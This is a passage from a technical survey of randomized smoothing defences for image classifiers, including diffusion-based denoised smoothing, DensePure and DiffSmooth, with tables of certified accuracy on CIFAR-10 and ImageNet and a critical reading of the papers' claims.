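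After fine-tuning with up to eight samples, the pretrained networks' gain still falls from 7 points at radius 0.25 to nothing at 1.0.

Noise is the most likely cause of this pattern. A classifier at σ = 0.25 cannot certify radius 1.0, so the results there need σ = 0.5 or more, which hides much of a 32 × 32 picture. More training images can help a network make better use of what remains visible, but they cannot restore what the noise has erased. A stricter vote requirement does not explain the pattern. The clean accuracy of the best classifiers at radius 0.75 suggests that they used σ = 0.25, so they would have needed 99.87% of the votes, whereas a classifier at σ = 0.5 needs only 97.7% for radius 1.0.

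Better training has also compensated for the lack of extra images at larger radii. Without extra data, Boosting reaches 52.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 and DRT reaches 39.8% at radius 1.0, both slightly higher than SmoothAdv trained with half a million extra images. At radius 0.25, however, no other method in the CIFAR-10 table comes within 3 points of the 74.9% that SmoothAdv reaches with the extra images.

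### Dual Randomized Smoothing: a noise level for each image

All these methods use the same σ for every image. Dual Randomized Smoothing, published by Sun and colleagues in December 2025, instead chooses σ for each image from a short list. The network that makes this choice, the estimator, is the only part they train from scratch. Their main experiments take the other parts from diffusion denoised smoothing's public models, with the ViT on CIFAR-10 and BEiT-large on ImageNet, so the results count as using extra data.

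To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues compute a rough certified radius for each training image at each σ, using only 100 noisy copies. They convert these radii Rᵢ into target probabilities exp(Rᵢ)/Σexp(Rⱼ). If the radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0, 1.6 and 0, then σ = 0.5 gets a target of 0.71. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets 0.36, because a wrong choice would reduce the radius by only 0.1. The Consistency penalty then makes the estimator's choice of σ more stable under noise, which raises the limit that this choice sets on the final radius.

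The certified accuracies below are in percent. Multiscale is Jeong and Shin's earlier method for varying σ, with a fine-tuned denoiser.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.75 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.75 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 0 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 7.3 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
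| Dual, same classifier | 41.3 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 15.6 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 45.3 | 34.2 | 8.8 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| Multiscale | 39.2 | 28.5 | 7.9 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 25.2 |

The 15.6% relative improvement over Multiscale at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is a gain of 6.1 percentage points. The dual scheme has lower accuracy than a fixed σ = 0.5 at the smaller radii, even after fine-tuning, but it certifies some images at radii where σ = 0.5 certifies none.

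The fine-tuned dual scheme also doesn't beat the best noise-trained networks at middle radii. One SmoothAdv network from 2019, at σ = 0.5 and without extra data, certifies 42% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 and 32% at 1.25, against 34.2% and 17.8% for the dual scheme. Its clean accuracy is much lower, at 57% against 70.5%. Salman and colleagues also drew ten times as many noisy copies, which makes a small difference at these radii. The theorem behind the dual scheme holds for any base classifier, so noise-trained networks could replace the pretrained parts.

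### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: a formula in place of noisy copies

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, aims to remove both the noisy training and most of the computation. They train a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet without noise, and describe no pretrained parts. The procedure for one image is:

1. Run the network once and compute how its last hidden layer would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
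2. Assume that the response stays linear for the full noise. The network's output scores then follow an approximately Gaussian distribution, with a mean and covariance that a formula supplies. The covariance also includes an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
3. Convert that Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge".
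4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put a lower bound on that share into the usual radius formula.

Sampling from the Dirichlet distribution takes little compute because it does not involve the network. Time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

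The reported certified accuracies, in percent at σ = 0.5, are also far above those of standard smoothing.

| Benchmark | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet | 67.0 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

These figures should not be ranked with the others, because the method does not establish a certificate in the same sense. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound on how often the real network gives the winning label under real noise, whereas Lin and colleagues bound how often that label wins in the Dirichlet model. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian one when the covariance is small, but the proof leaves a constant unspecified, and they do not adjust the radius for the error. They also assume that the linear approximation holds, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has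 a length of about 28, much larger than the tiny changes from which the approximation extrapolates.

Lin and colleagues' own baseline shows how large the error can be. When they sampled real noisy copies for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was right on 8.4% of images. The Laplace bridge gives 85.4% for a network of the same kind at the same σ. Both numbers cannot describe the same majority vote, and the radius formula applies only to that vote. The effect of noisy training also suggests an error, because it slightly lowers the scores of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing even though it makes the real vote far more reliable. They attribute the drop to a worse fit between the network's outputs and the approximation.

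## A denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier

Training on noisy images prepares a network for smoothing, but some defenders cannot or would rather not retrain their classifier. A company that sells image recognition over the internet may not want to maintain a second model, and its customers have no access to the weights. Denoised smoothing works for both because it leaves the classifier unchanged and removes most of the noise from each copy of an image before the classifier labels it.

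### Training a denoiser for the job

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser D, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one, in front of a pretrained classifier f. The new base classifier therefore labels a noisy copy x + δ as f(D(x + δ)). The rest of the smoothing procedure stays the same. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two losses.

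The mean-squared-error loss makes the output match the clean image pixel by pixel:

E‖D(x + δ) − x‖²

The stability loss makes the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one:

E[CE(F(D(x + δ)), f(x))]

Here F gives the classifier's probabilities for all classes, f(x) is its label for the clean image, and CE is the cross-entropy between the two. The classifier supplies the labels, so this loss needs no human ones. It needs gradients from the classifier, even though only the denoiser's weights change. For a classifier with secret weights, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser against public classifiers instead, and the denoiser still worked on the secret one.

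Training with the stability loss from scratch required too much computation on ImageNet, so for that dataset they trained with the mean-squared-error loss first and then fine-tuned with the stability loss. The table gives certified accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Base classifier | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4 | 0 | 0 |
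| With denoiser, weights secret | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| With denoiser, weights known | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 52 | 39 | 29 |

Adding the denoiser made a useless base classifier modestly effective, but it remained far behind a network trained on noise. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 41% with the denoiser and 45% with the noise-trained network. Denoisers trained with the stability loss gave better certificates but worse images. In one example, a denoised image of an elephant had strange artefacts that the mean-squared-error version lacked.

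Salman and colleagues also defended four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models behind them. Each noisy copy required another query, so they used only 100 copies for each of 100 images. At σ = 0.25 and the usual error rate, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.38. The denoiser still improved certified accuracy on all four services.

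### Why the proof covers the denoiser

Several earlier defences also cleaned images before classifying them, but they tried to remove the adversarial perturbation itself, and stronger attacks broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, and the proof holds regardless of how well it does this.

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, as long as the defender adds the noise to the raw input before any other processing. A bad denoiser reduces the votes for the top class and shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

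The denoiser can use random numbers, provided that it draws new ones for every noisy copy, because the proof depends only on the probability of each label for a given noisy image. As in ordinary smoothing, the certificate applies only to the majority vote.

### Diffusion denoised smoothing, step by step

Diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS) uses a public diffusion model as the denoiser D. Lee tried a similar combination in 2021 and certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time were not good enough. They say DDS needs no new technical ideas apart from a conversion between two ways of adding noise.

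Smoothing adds noise to an image and leaves the image itself at full strength. A diffusion model at timestep t expects a mixture in which the image has faded:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. Multiplying the smoothing copy x + δ by √α fades the image by the right amount and leaves noise with variance ασ². This matches the diffusion model's noise when ασ² = 1 − α, so

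σ² = (1 − α)/α, or equivalently α = 1/(1 + σ²)

Diffusion models also usually work with colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the 0 to 1 scale on which σ is defined, so σ has to double before it enters the formula. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) write out this step in *DiffSmooth*. For σ = 0.5, the doubled value is 1, which gives α = 0.5.

The timestep then depends on the model's noise schedule. Carlini and colleagues give a cosine schedule as an example. If its small offset is set to zero, it becomes α = cos²(πt/2T), where T is the number of steps, and α is 0.5 exactly halfway through. With 1,000 steps, the three usual noise levels correspond to these timesteps:

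| σ on the 0–1 scale | α | Timestep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 295 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 705 |

The procedure at σ = 0.5 is as follows, with one colour value as an example.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image. Suppose a value of 0.80 becomes 1.10.
2. Convert to the −1 to 1 scale, which gives 1.20, and multiply by √α, which gives 0.85.
3. Run the diffusion model once at timestep 500 to estimate ε. The true value here is 0.6, and suppose the estimate is 0.5.
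4. Subtract √(1 − α) times the estimate and divide by √α. The result is 0.70, or 0.85 on the original scale, which is close to the true 0.80.
5. Give the denoised image to the classifier and record its label.
6. Repeat with fresh noise, 100,000 times on CIFAR-10 or 10,000 times on ImageNet, and compute the radius from the votes.

One diffusion model works at every noise level, whereas a noise-trained classifier or a custom denoiser usually has to be trained separately for each. But running the diffusion model adds computation. On an A100 graphics card, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 copies of a CIFAR-10 image per second, so certifying one image takes about two minutes. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of one image on an RTX A6000 card, but only 11 seconds to classify them with a ResNet-50.

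### Results on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues tested DDS on 1,000 ImageNet images in 2022, with BEiT-large as the classifier. These are the certified accuracies in percent.

| σ | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

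At radius 0.5, DDS's 71.1% was 14 percentage points above the best noise-trained classifiers and more than double the result with a custom denoiser. In Carlini and colleagues' table, DDS leads only at radii 0.5 and 1.0, although they write that it beats all earlier defences up to radius 2. DRT, the ensemble method from 2021, is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0, DRT certifies 23.4% of images and DDS 13.1%, even though DRT's networks were trained without extra data and BEiT was trained on 14 million extra images.

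Carlini and colleagues suggest that diffusion models "hallucinate" when an image is very noisy, adding features of another class that mislead the classifier. Their evidence, a set of pictures at σ = 1.0, supports this explanation better for repeated denoising than for the single pass that DDS uses. The full sequence of passes produces sharp pictures with details that were not in the original, while a single pass produces blurry but mostly faithful ones.

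Blur may therefore explain much of the fall, because BEiT learned from sharp photographs, while a noise-trained network has learned to use whatever detail remains in a noisy image. The small number of noisy copies explains less, because Zhang and colleagues also used 10,000 copies to certify two noise-trained ResNet-50s and got within two points of the published results at radius 3.0.

### Why diffusion models denoise better than custom denoisers

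DDS uses a diffusion model as a denoiser, in one pass at one noise level. Salman and colleagues had trained denoisers for that task, but theirs did much worse. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They used each model to denoise noisy images in one pass, then measured the percentage that the same off-the-shelf ViT labelled correctly.

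| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| Everything from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

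Surprisingly, a model trained only at σ = 0.5 scores 60.1% at that level, while one trained on the full range scores 72.3%. One possible reason is that lightly noised images show fine detail that heavy noise hides, so a network trained on them learns more about what real images look like. Consistent with this, adding only weaker noise to the training raises accuracy at σ = 0.25 from 79.0% to 84.5%. Training on noise far above the test level has less effect, and at σ = 1.0 training on the full range gives slightly lower accuracy than training on the range from 0 to 1.0.

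All seven models were trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the 12-point gain at σ = 0.5 required no extra data to train the denoiser. However, the experiment measures accuracy on single denoised copies, not certified accuracy. It also does not test the effect of network size, although the diffusion model in DDS is far larger than the 2020 denoisers.

### One pass or many

At each step of image generation, a diffusion model's network estimates the clean image, and the program then mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy one. DDS stops after the first estimate. Carlini and colleagues argue that this preserves more information, because the noisy copy already contains all the available information about the original and each addition of fresh noise destroys some of it. They found that classifiers were more accurate on images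 denoised in one pass than on images put through the full sequence.

Another sampler takes many steps without adding fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times for each image. The table shows accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images, in percent.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One pass | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | Many steps, no fresh noise | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
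| ViT | One pass | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | Many steps, no fresh noise | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

The damage seems to come from the fresh noise, not from repetition itself. The Wide-ResNet gains 18 points at σ = 1.0 and nearly matches the ViT, which benefits from pretraining on extra data. Carlini and colleagues did not compute certificates with this sampler, which would take 35 times as many diffusion passes.

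*Consistency Purification* (2024) proposes an alternative that needs less computation: a consistency model, which learns to predict the end of a denoising path in one pass. This method certified more images than one-pass diffusion denoising on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. At the largest radius in the ImageNet comparison, certified accuracy rose from 7% to 13%.

### DensePure: many random reconstructions and a vote

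DensePure, which Xiao and colleagues published later in 2022, keeps the fresh noise and uses it to produce 40 different reconstructions of each noisy copy, each in 10 denoising steps. The classifier labels every reconstruction, and the most common label becomes that copy's single vote in the smoothing procedure.

The justification starts from a theorem about an ideal diffusion model. Given a noisy or attacked image x_a, the full reverse process produces a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

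p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖²/2σ²)

where p(x) is the density of x among natural images. This is Bayes' rule. A reconstruction is likely if it is a plausible image and lies close to the input. If most of the plausible images nearby show a panda, most of the reconstructions will too.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single pass instead produces an output close to the average of all these reconstructions, with an error that depends on how well the model was trained. Averaging many sharp pictures of a panda in slightly different positions gives a blurred panda, which a classifier trained on sharp pictures may not recognise. DensePure has the classifier label each sharp picture separately and combines the labels instead of the pixels.

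Xiao and colleagues also work out which attacks an idealised version would resist, one that always returns the single most likely reconstruction. Let x₀ be the original image and x₁ an image of another class at distance d. If the attacker moves x₀ a distance a straight towards x₁, then x₀ remains the likelier reconstruction as long as

a < d/2 + (σ²/d) · log(p(x₀)/p(x₁))

The boundary is halfway between the two images if they are equally plausible, and closer to x₁ if x₀ is more plausible. The attack also fails if the most likely reconstruction is a different image of the correct class. The safe region is therefore a union of regions around all images of the correct class, and it can be much larger than the region around x₀ alone. Nobody can compute this region for real photographs. The theorem therefore serves as motivation for the method, and the certificate still comes from ordinary smoothing.

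Voting helps only when the correct label is already the most common one. With two classes, if each reconstruction of a noisy copy has a 60% chance of getting the right label, a majority vote over 40 reconstructions is right about 90% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, voting lowers it to about 10%. Xiao and colleagues found that extra denoising steps reduced certified accuracy without the vote and increased it with the vote. The benefit levelled off at about 40 reconstructions.

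For comparison, they reran DDS with the same models on their own sample of 500 ImageNet images. The table gives certified accuracies in percent at the best of the three noise levels.

| Defence | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, original results | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS, new run | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
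| Gain over the new run | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 6.8 |

The last row is the fair comparison. More than half of DensePure's 16.5-point gain over the original DDS results at radius 1.5 comes from the difference between the two runs of DDS. That difference is too large for the choice of test images alone to explain, so some detail of the implementation probably changed as well.

On CIFAR-10 the discrepancy goes the other way. At radius 0.5, DensePure certifies 64.6% of images, 8.4 points more than the new run of DDS but only 1.6 more than the original result. At radius 1.0 it certifies 37.4%, 5 to 6 points more than both. The evidence that DensePure improves on DDS is therefore strongest at the larger radii, where DDS was weakest.

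These gains require a great deal of computation. With 40 runs of 10 steps, DensePure uses the diffusion model 400 times for every noisy copy, or 4 million times to certify one ImageNet image. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for DDS, that would take one graphics card about 61 hours. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and report that 10 runs of 2 steps still give useful certificates.

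### DiffSmooth: putting some noise back

Since denoising takes about 50 times as long as classifying, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the vote with extra classifications rather than extra denoising. Their method, DiffSmooth, cleans each noisy copy once with the diffusion model, as DDS does. It then makes 21 versions of the cleaned image by adding weaker noise, averages the classifier's probabilities over them, and takes the top label as that copy's vote. Certifying an ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 takes 776 seconds with 21 versions and 564 seconds with one.

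DiffSmooth uses a classifier trained on noisy images, so only its denoiser is strictly off-the-shelf. For the smaller networks, Zhang and colleagues downloaded classifiers that other researchers had trained for smoothing, some with plain noise and some with SmoothAdv. They fine-tuned BEiT-large themselves for 30 epochs on noisy ImageNet images. DiffSmooth therefore differs in kind from DDS and DensePure, although all three use the same diffusion models.

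The method's two steps, denoising and then adding noise back, depend on each other. A classifier trained on noisy images does worse on denoised ones because they differ from its training data. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, putting a denoiser in front of noise-trained ResNet-50s without restoring any noise gave at most 40.6% certified accuracy, while the SmoothAdv network alone reached 52.6%. Adding the extra noise without denoising first also reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

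The combination does better than either part. The certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, are:

| Network | Defence | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SmoothAdv alone | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffSmooth with SmoothAdv | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| BEiT-large | Noise training alone | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
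| BEiT-large | DDS | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT-large | DiffSmooth | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

In the third row, BEiT fine-tuned on noisy images, with no denoiser, stays within 4 points of DDS at every radius and beats it at 2.0 and 3.0. This suggests that most of DDS's lead over earlier noise-trained networks at small radii came from BEiT and not from the diffusion model. The diffusion model made it possible to reach that level without retraining the classifier.

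Zhang and colleagues report that DiffSmooth beats every method they compare it with, but they don't compare it with DensePure. DensePure's published ImageNet results are 0.6 to 4.6 points higher at all five radii, though it uses several hundred times as many diffusion passes. DiffSmooth can also get better results than DDS at moderate radii with less computation. With 2,000 noisy copies and 5 versions of each, it makes as many classifications as DDS (10,000) with a fifth of the denoising, and certifies 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. With so few copies, however, it cannot certify any radius above about 2.7.

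DiffSmooth's CIFAR-10 results let us compare the value of a diffusion model with that of extra images. The classifiers are ResNet-110s trained with SmoothAdv, with and without the half-million unlabelled images. The figures are percentages.

| Defence | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv alone | 66.8 | 57.2 | 47.2 | 37.6 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 71.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 39.4 |
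| DiffSmooth | 72.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 |
| DiffSmooth with extra data | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 |

A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 adds 4 to 6 points. The extra images add about as much at the three smaller radii and less at radius 1.0. Using both helps further. These results call for some caution because Zhang and colleagues tried several strengths for the restored noise and reported the best at each radius, on 500 test images.

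In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that DiffSmooth relies on much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing, which they consider risky when an attacker is involved. Zhang and colleagues do make assumptions about the distribution of images to prove that denoised images stay close to the originals, but their certification procedure does not use that result. It treats the denoiser, the restored noise and the classifier as one base classifier and applies the standard sampling and radius formula, so the certificates hold even if the assumptions are false.

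### Guiding the denoiser with the original image

Shpilevskiy and colleagues' own method starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the image. At each of 20 steps, the diffusion model predicts a clean image x̂, which the program moves towards the real input x by replacing it with x̂ + s(x − x̂), where s is 0.8 or 0.9. The program then adds fresh noise for the next step.

The program uses the real image repeatedly, so the standard smoothing proof does not apply directly. Shpilevskiy and colleagues instead use differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a noisy output can reveal about its input. Each guided step uses up part of a fixed budget, and stronger guidance or weaker noise uses up more. Once the budget runs out, the program stops using the real image. They prove that the complete process then has the same certified radius formula as smoothing that adds noise σ once.

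They tested the method on 250 ImageNet images and reported certified accuracy at radius 0, the share of images that get the right label without an abstention. At σ = 1.0, DDS was best with 62.0%, and the new method had 60.4% with five votes per copy. The new method led DDS 46.8% to 38.4% at σ = 1.5 and 32.0% to 26.8% at σ = 2.0. DensePure with five votes was about a point behind the new method at both levels, well within the sampling error. The advantage over DDS therefore appears only above the noise levels that most papers use.

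They also found that voting raised certified accuracy but tended to lower plain accuracy, which ignores abstentions. Voting strengthens the leading label on easy images but can strengthen a wrong label on hard ones.

### What denoising costs in ordinary accuracy

BEiT-large's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images falls from 88.6% without a defence to 60.0% when it is used in DDS at σ = 1.0. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the drop comes from detail that the noise destroyed and the denoiser could not restore.

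In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on other tasks. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and trained a small output network for each task. The denoiser was a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They compared a low and a high noise level, which correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 in the diffusion model's schedule. These are the results for the largest DINOv2 model on unattacked images.

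| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy in percent | 97.5 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| Segmentation, overlap in percent | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Image retrieval, precision in percent | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Classification suffers least because the other tasks depend more on exact shapes and textures. The error in depth estimation rises by 57%. Larger models do not avoid the problem, since the smallest version of DINOv2 also loses about 14 points in classification. Belousov and colleagues denoised each image once and did not take a majority vote, so the figures measure performance on single denoised copies and do not include certified radii.

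Low noise barely reduces accuracy, but it also protects very little. At σ = 0.02, even 100,000 copies could not certify a radius above about 0.09. Belousov and colleagues attacked the system with changes of up to 3/255 in every colour value, which can add up to an ℓ2 size of about 4.6. One of their attacks reduced classification accuracy to 2.2% despite the low-noise denoising. High-noise denoising withstood all the attacks they tried, but it reduced accuracy, as the table shows. An ℓ2 size of 4.6 exceeds every radius in the ImageNet results above, so this resistance is empirical and not certified.

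## What the classifier's pretraining data contributes

Diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS) uses outside images mainly through its classifier, a ViT or BEiT pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k. The most direct way to estimate how much those images contribute is to keep the denoiser and replace the classifier with one trained only on the benchmark.

### Four classifiers behind one denoiser

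Carlini and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 in 2022, comparing the ViT with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained only on the benchmark's 50,000 images. They tested both networks unchanged, and again after fine-tuning each on denoised CIFAR-10 training images, which added no outside data. The table gives certified accuracies in percent on all 10,000 test images, at the best noise level for each radius.

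| Classifier | Extra data | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| ViT | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

With both networks unchanged, the ViT leads by 5 to 7 points at every radius. The standard error of each score is at most half a point, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap is also larger than the 2.7-point difference between the two networks on ordinary photographs. Certification magnifies small differences because, at σ = 0.25, an image needs about 84% of the votes for radius 0.25 and 97.7% for radius 0.5. If a network mislabels slightly more of the noisy copies, the image can fail to be certified even though the correct label still gets the most votes.

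Fine-tuning adds 6 to 10 points to the Wide-ResNet but only about 3 to the ViT. Without any outside images, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet matches the unchanged ViT at radius 0.25 and beats it at the other three radii. It trails the fine-tuned ViT by 2.6 and 1.7 points at the two smaller radii and leads it by 0.8 and 0.9 points at the two larger ones. Those leads are small enough that another training run might reverse them, so they are better evidence that pretraining stops helping at larger radii than that it does harm.

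Pretraining keeps its advantage in clean accuracy, however. These are the ViT's leads over the Wide-ResNet at σ = 0.25, in percentage points:

| | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Both fine-tuned | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | −0.8 |

After fine-tuning, the ViT labels more images correctly than the Wide-ResNet, but it certifies a smaller share of its correct answers at radius 0.75 (53% against 58%). The half-million extra images in SmoothAdv also helped most at small radii. This may be because extra data mostly help with images that are hard to recognise, and these rarely get the nearly unanimous votes that a large radius requires.

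Carlini and colleagues write that the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet beats earlier randomized smoothing results without external data. That is true at radii 0.25 and 0.5, but the best noise-trained ensembles of the time are about 3 points ahead at 0.75 and 1.0. Without fine-tuning, the Wide-ResNet only ties with Boosting at radius 0.25 and is 4.7 points behind it at 0.5. So on CIFAR-10, the original, fully off-the-shelf version of DDS owed its lead over noise-trained networks to the pretrained classifier.

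### Tolerance of denoised images

Carlini and colleagues attribute the ViT's advantage to its greater tolerance of the changes that noising and denoising make to an image. Their measurements on single denoised copies support this, since the ViT's lead grows from 2.7 points on ordinary photographs to 15.0 points on the blurry copies produced at σ = 1.0.

The many-step sampler without fresh noise removes nearly all of the ViT's lead over the Wide-ResNet. The Wide-ResNet has evidently learned the ten classes well enough to nearly match the ViT when the denoised images look more like its training images. Fine-tuning addresses the same mismatch by changing the network to suit the images, and later methods have refined this step. Neither the sampler nor fine-tuning needs outside data, although Carlini and colleagues computed certificates only for fine-tuning.

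The ViT does better because it tolerates blur, but the source of that tolerance is unclear. Pretraining on 14 million varied photographs could have taught it to cope with blur. Its transformer design or larger size, with 87 million parameters against the Wide-ResNet's 36 million, could also explain the tolerance. Its CIFAR-10 training may also have prepared it for blurry input, because the images were enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels and look soft even without denoising.

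A later run of DDS suggests that the choice of convolutional network matters too. In 2024 Chen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a newer diffusion model and a Wide-ResNet-70-2, which is deeper and narrower than the Wide-ResNet-28-10. They certified 76.6% of 512 test images at radius 0.25, 59.8% at 0.5 and 41.0% at 0.75. The result at 0.25 equals the ViT's, and the result at 0.5 is roughly midway between the ViT's and the older Wide-ResNet's.

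Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of diffusion model makes little difference, because their figures are close to published results for DDS with a ViT. But they also changed the classifier, and a better denoiser could have made up for a weaker classifier. They don't say what data the classifier was trained on. If it was trained only on CIFAR-10, their result is further evidence that a defender can close much of the gap without outside images.

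### The same swap in DensePure

Xiao and colleagues extended the test to ImageNet in 2022, using both DDS and DensePure, their method of voting over 40 random reconstructions of each noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, they used the same two kinds of classifier as Carlini and colleagues. On ImageNet, they replaced BEiT-large with Wide-ResNet-50-2, a convolutional network trained only on the benchmark's 1.28 million images. They report these certified accuracies, in percent, at σ = 0.25.

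| Benchmark | Defence | Classifier | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDS | ViT | 93 | 76 | 57 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDS | Wide-ResNet | 86 | 66 | 55 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | DensePure | ViT | 92 | 82 | 69 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10 | DensePure | Wide-ResNet | 90 | 77 | 63 | 50 |
| ImageNet | DDS | BEiT | 77 | 76 | 71 | 60 |
| ImageNet | DDS | Wide-ResNet | 73 | 67 | 57 | 48 |
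| ImageNet | DensePure | BEiT | 80 | 78 | 76 | 71 |
| ImageNet | DensePure | Wide-ResNet | 81 | 72 | 66 | 61 |

These numbers are much less precise than those of Carlini and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues say they evaluated 500 images per benchmark, but this table probably comes from about 100. Every entry is a whole number, and the CIFAR-10 figures for the ViT differ by up to 5.6 points from the 500-image results elsewhere in the paper. Their evaluation program, *eval_certified_densepure.py*, certifies every hundredth test image by default, which gives 100 images on CIFAR-10. With 100 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

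Still, the pretrained classifier does better in all twelve comparisons at radii above zero. These comparisons share images, so they aren't independent, but the average gap for DDS on CIFAR-10 is about 7 points, close to the 6 points on the full test set.

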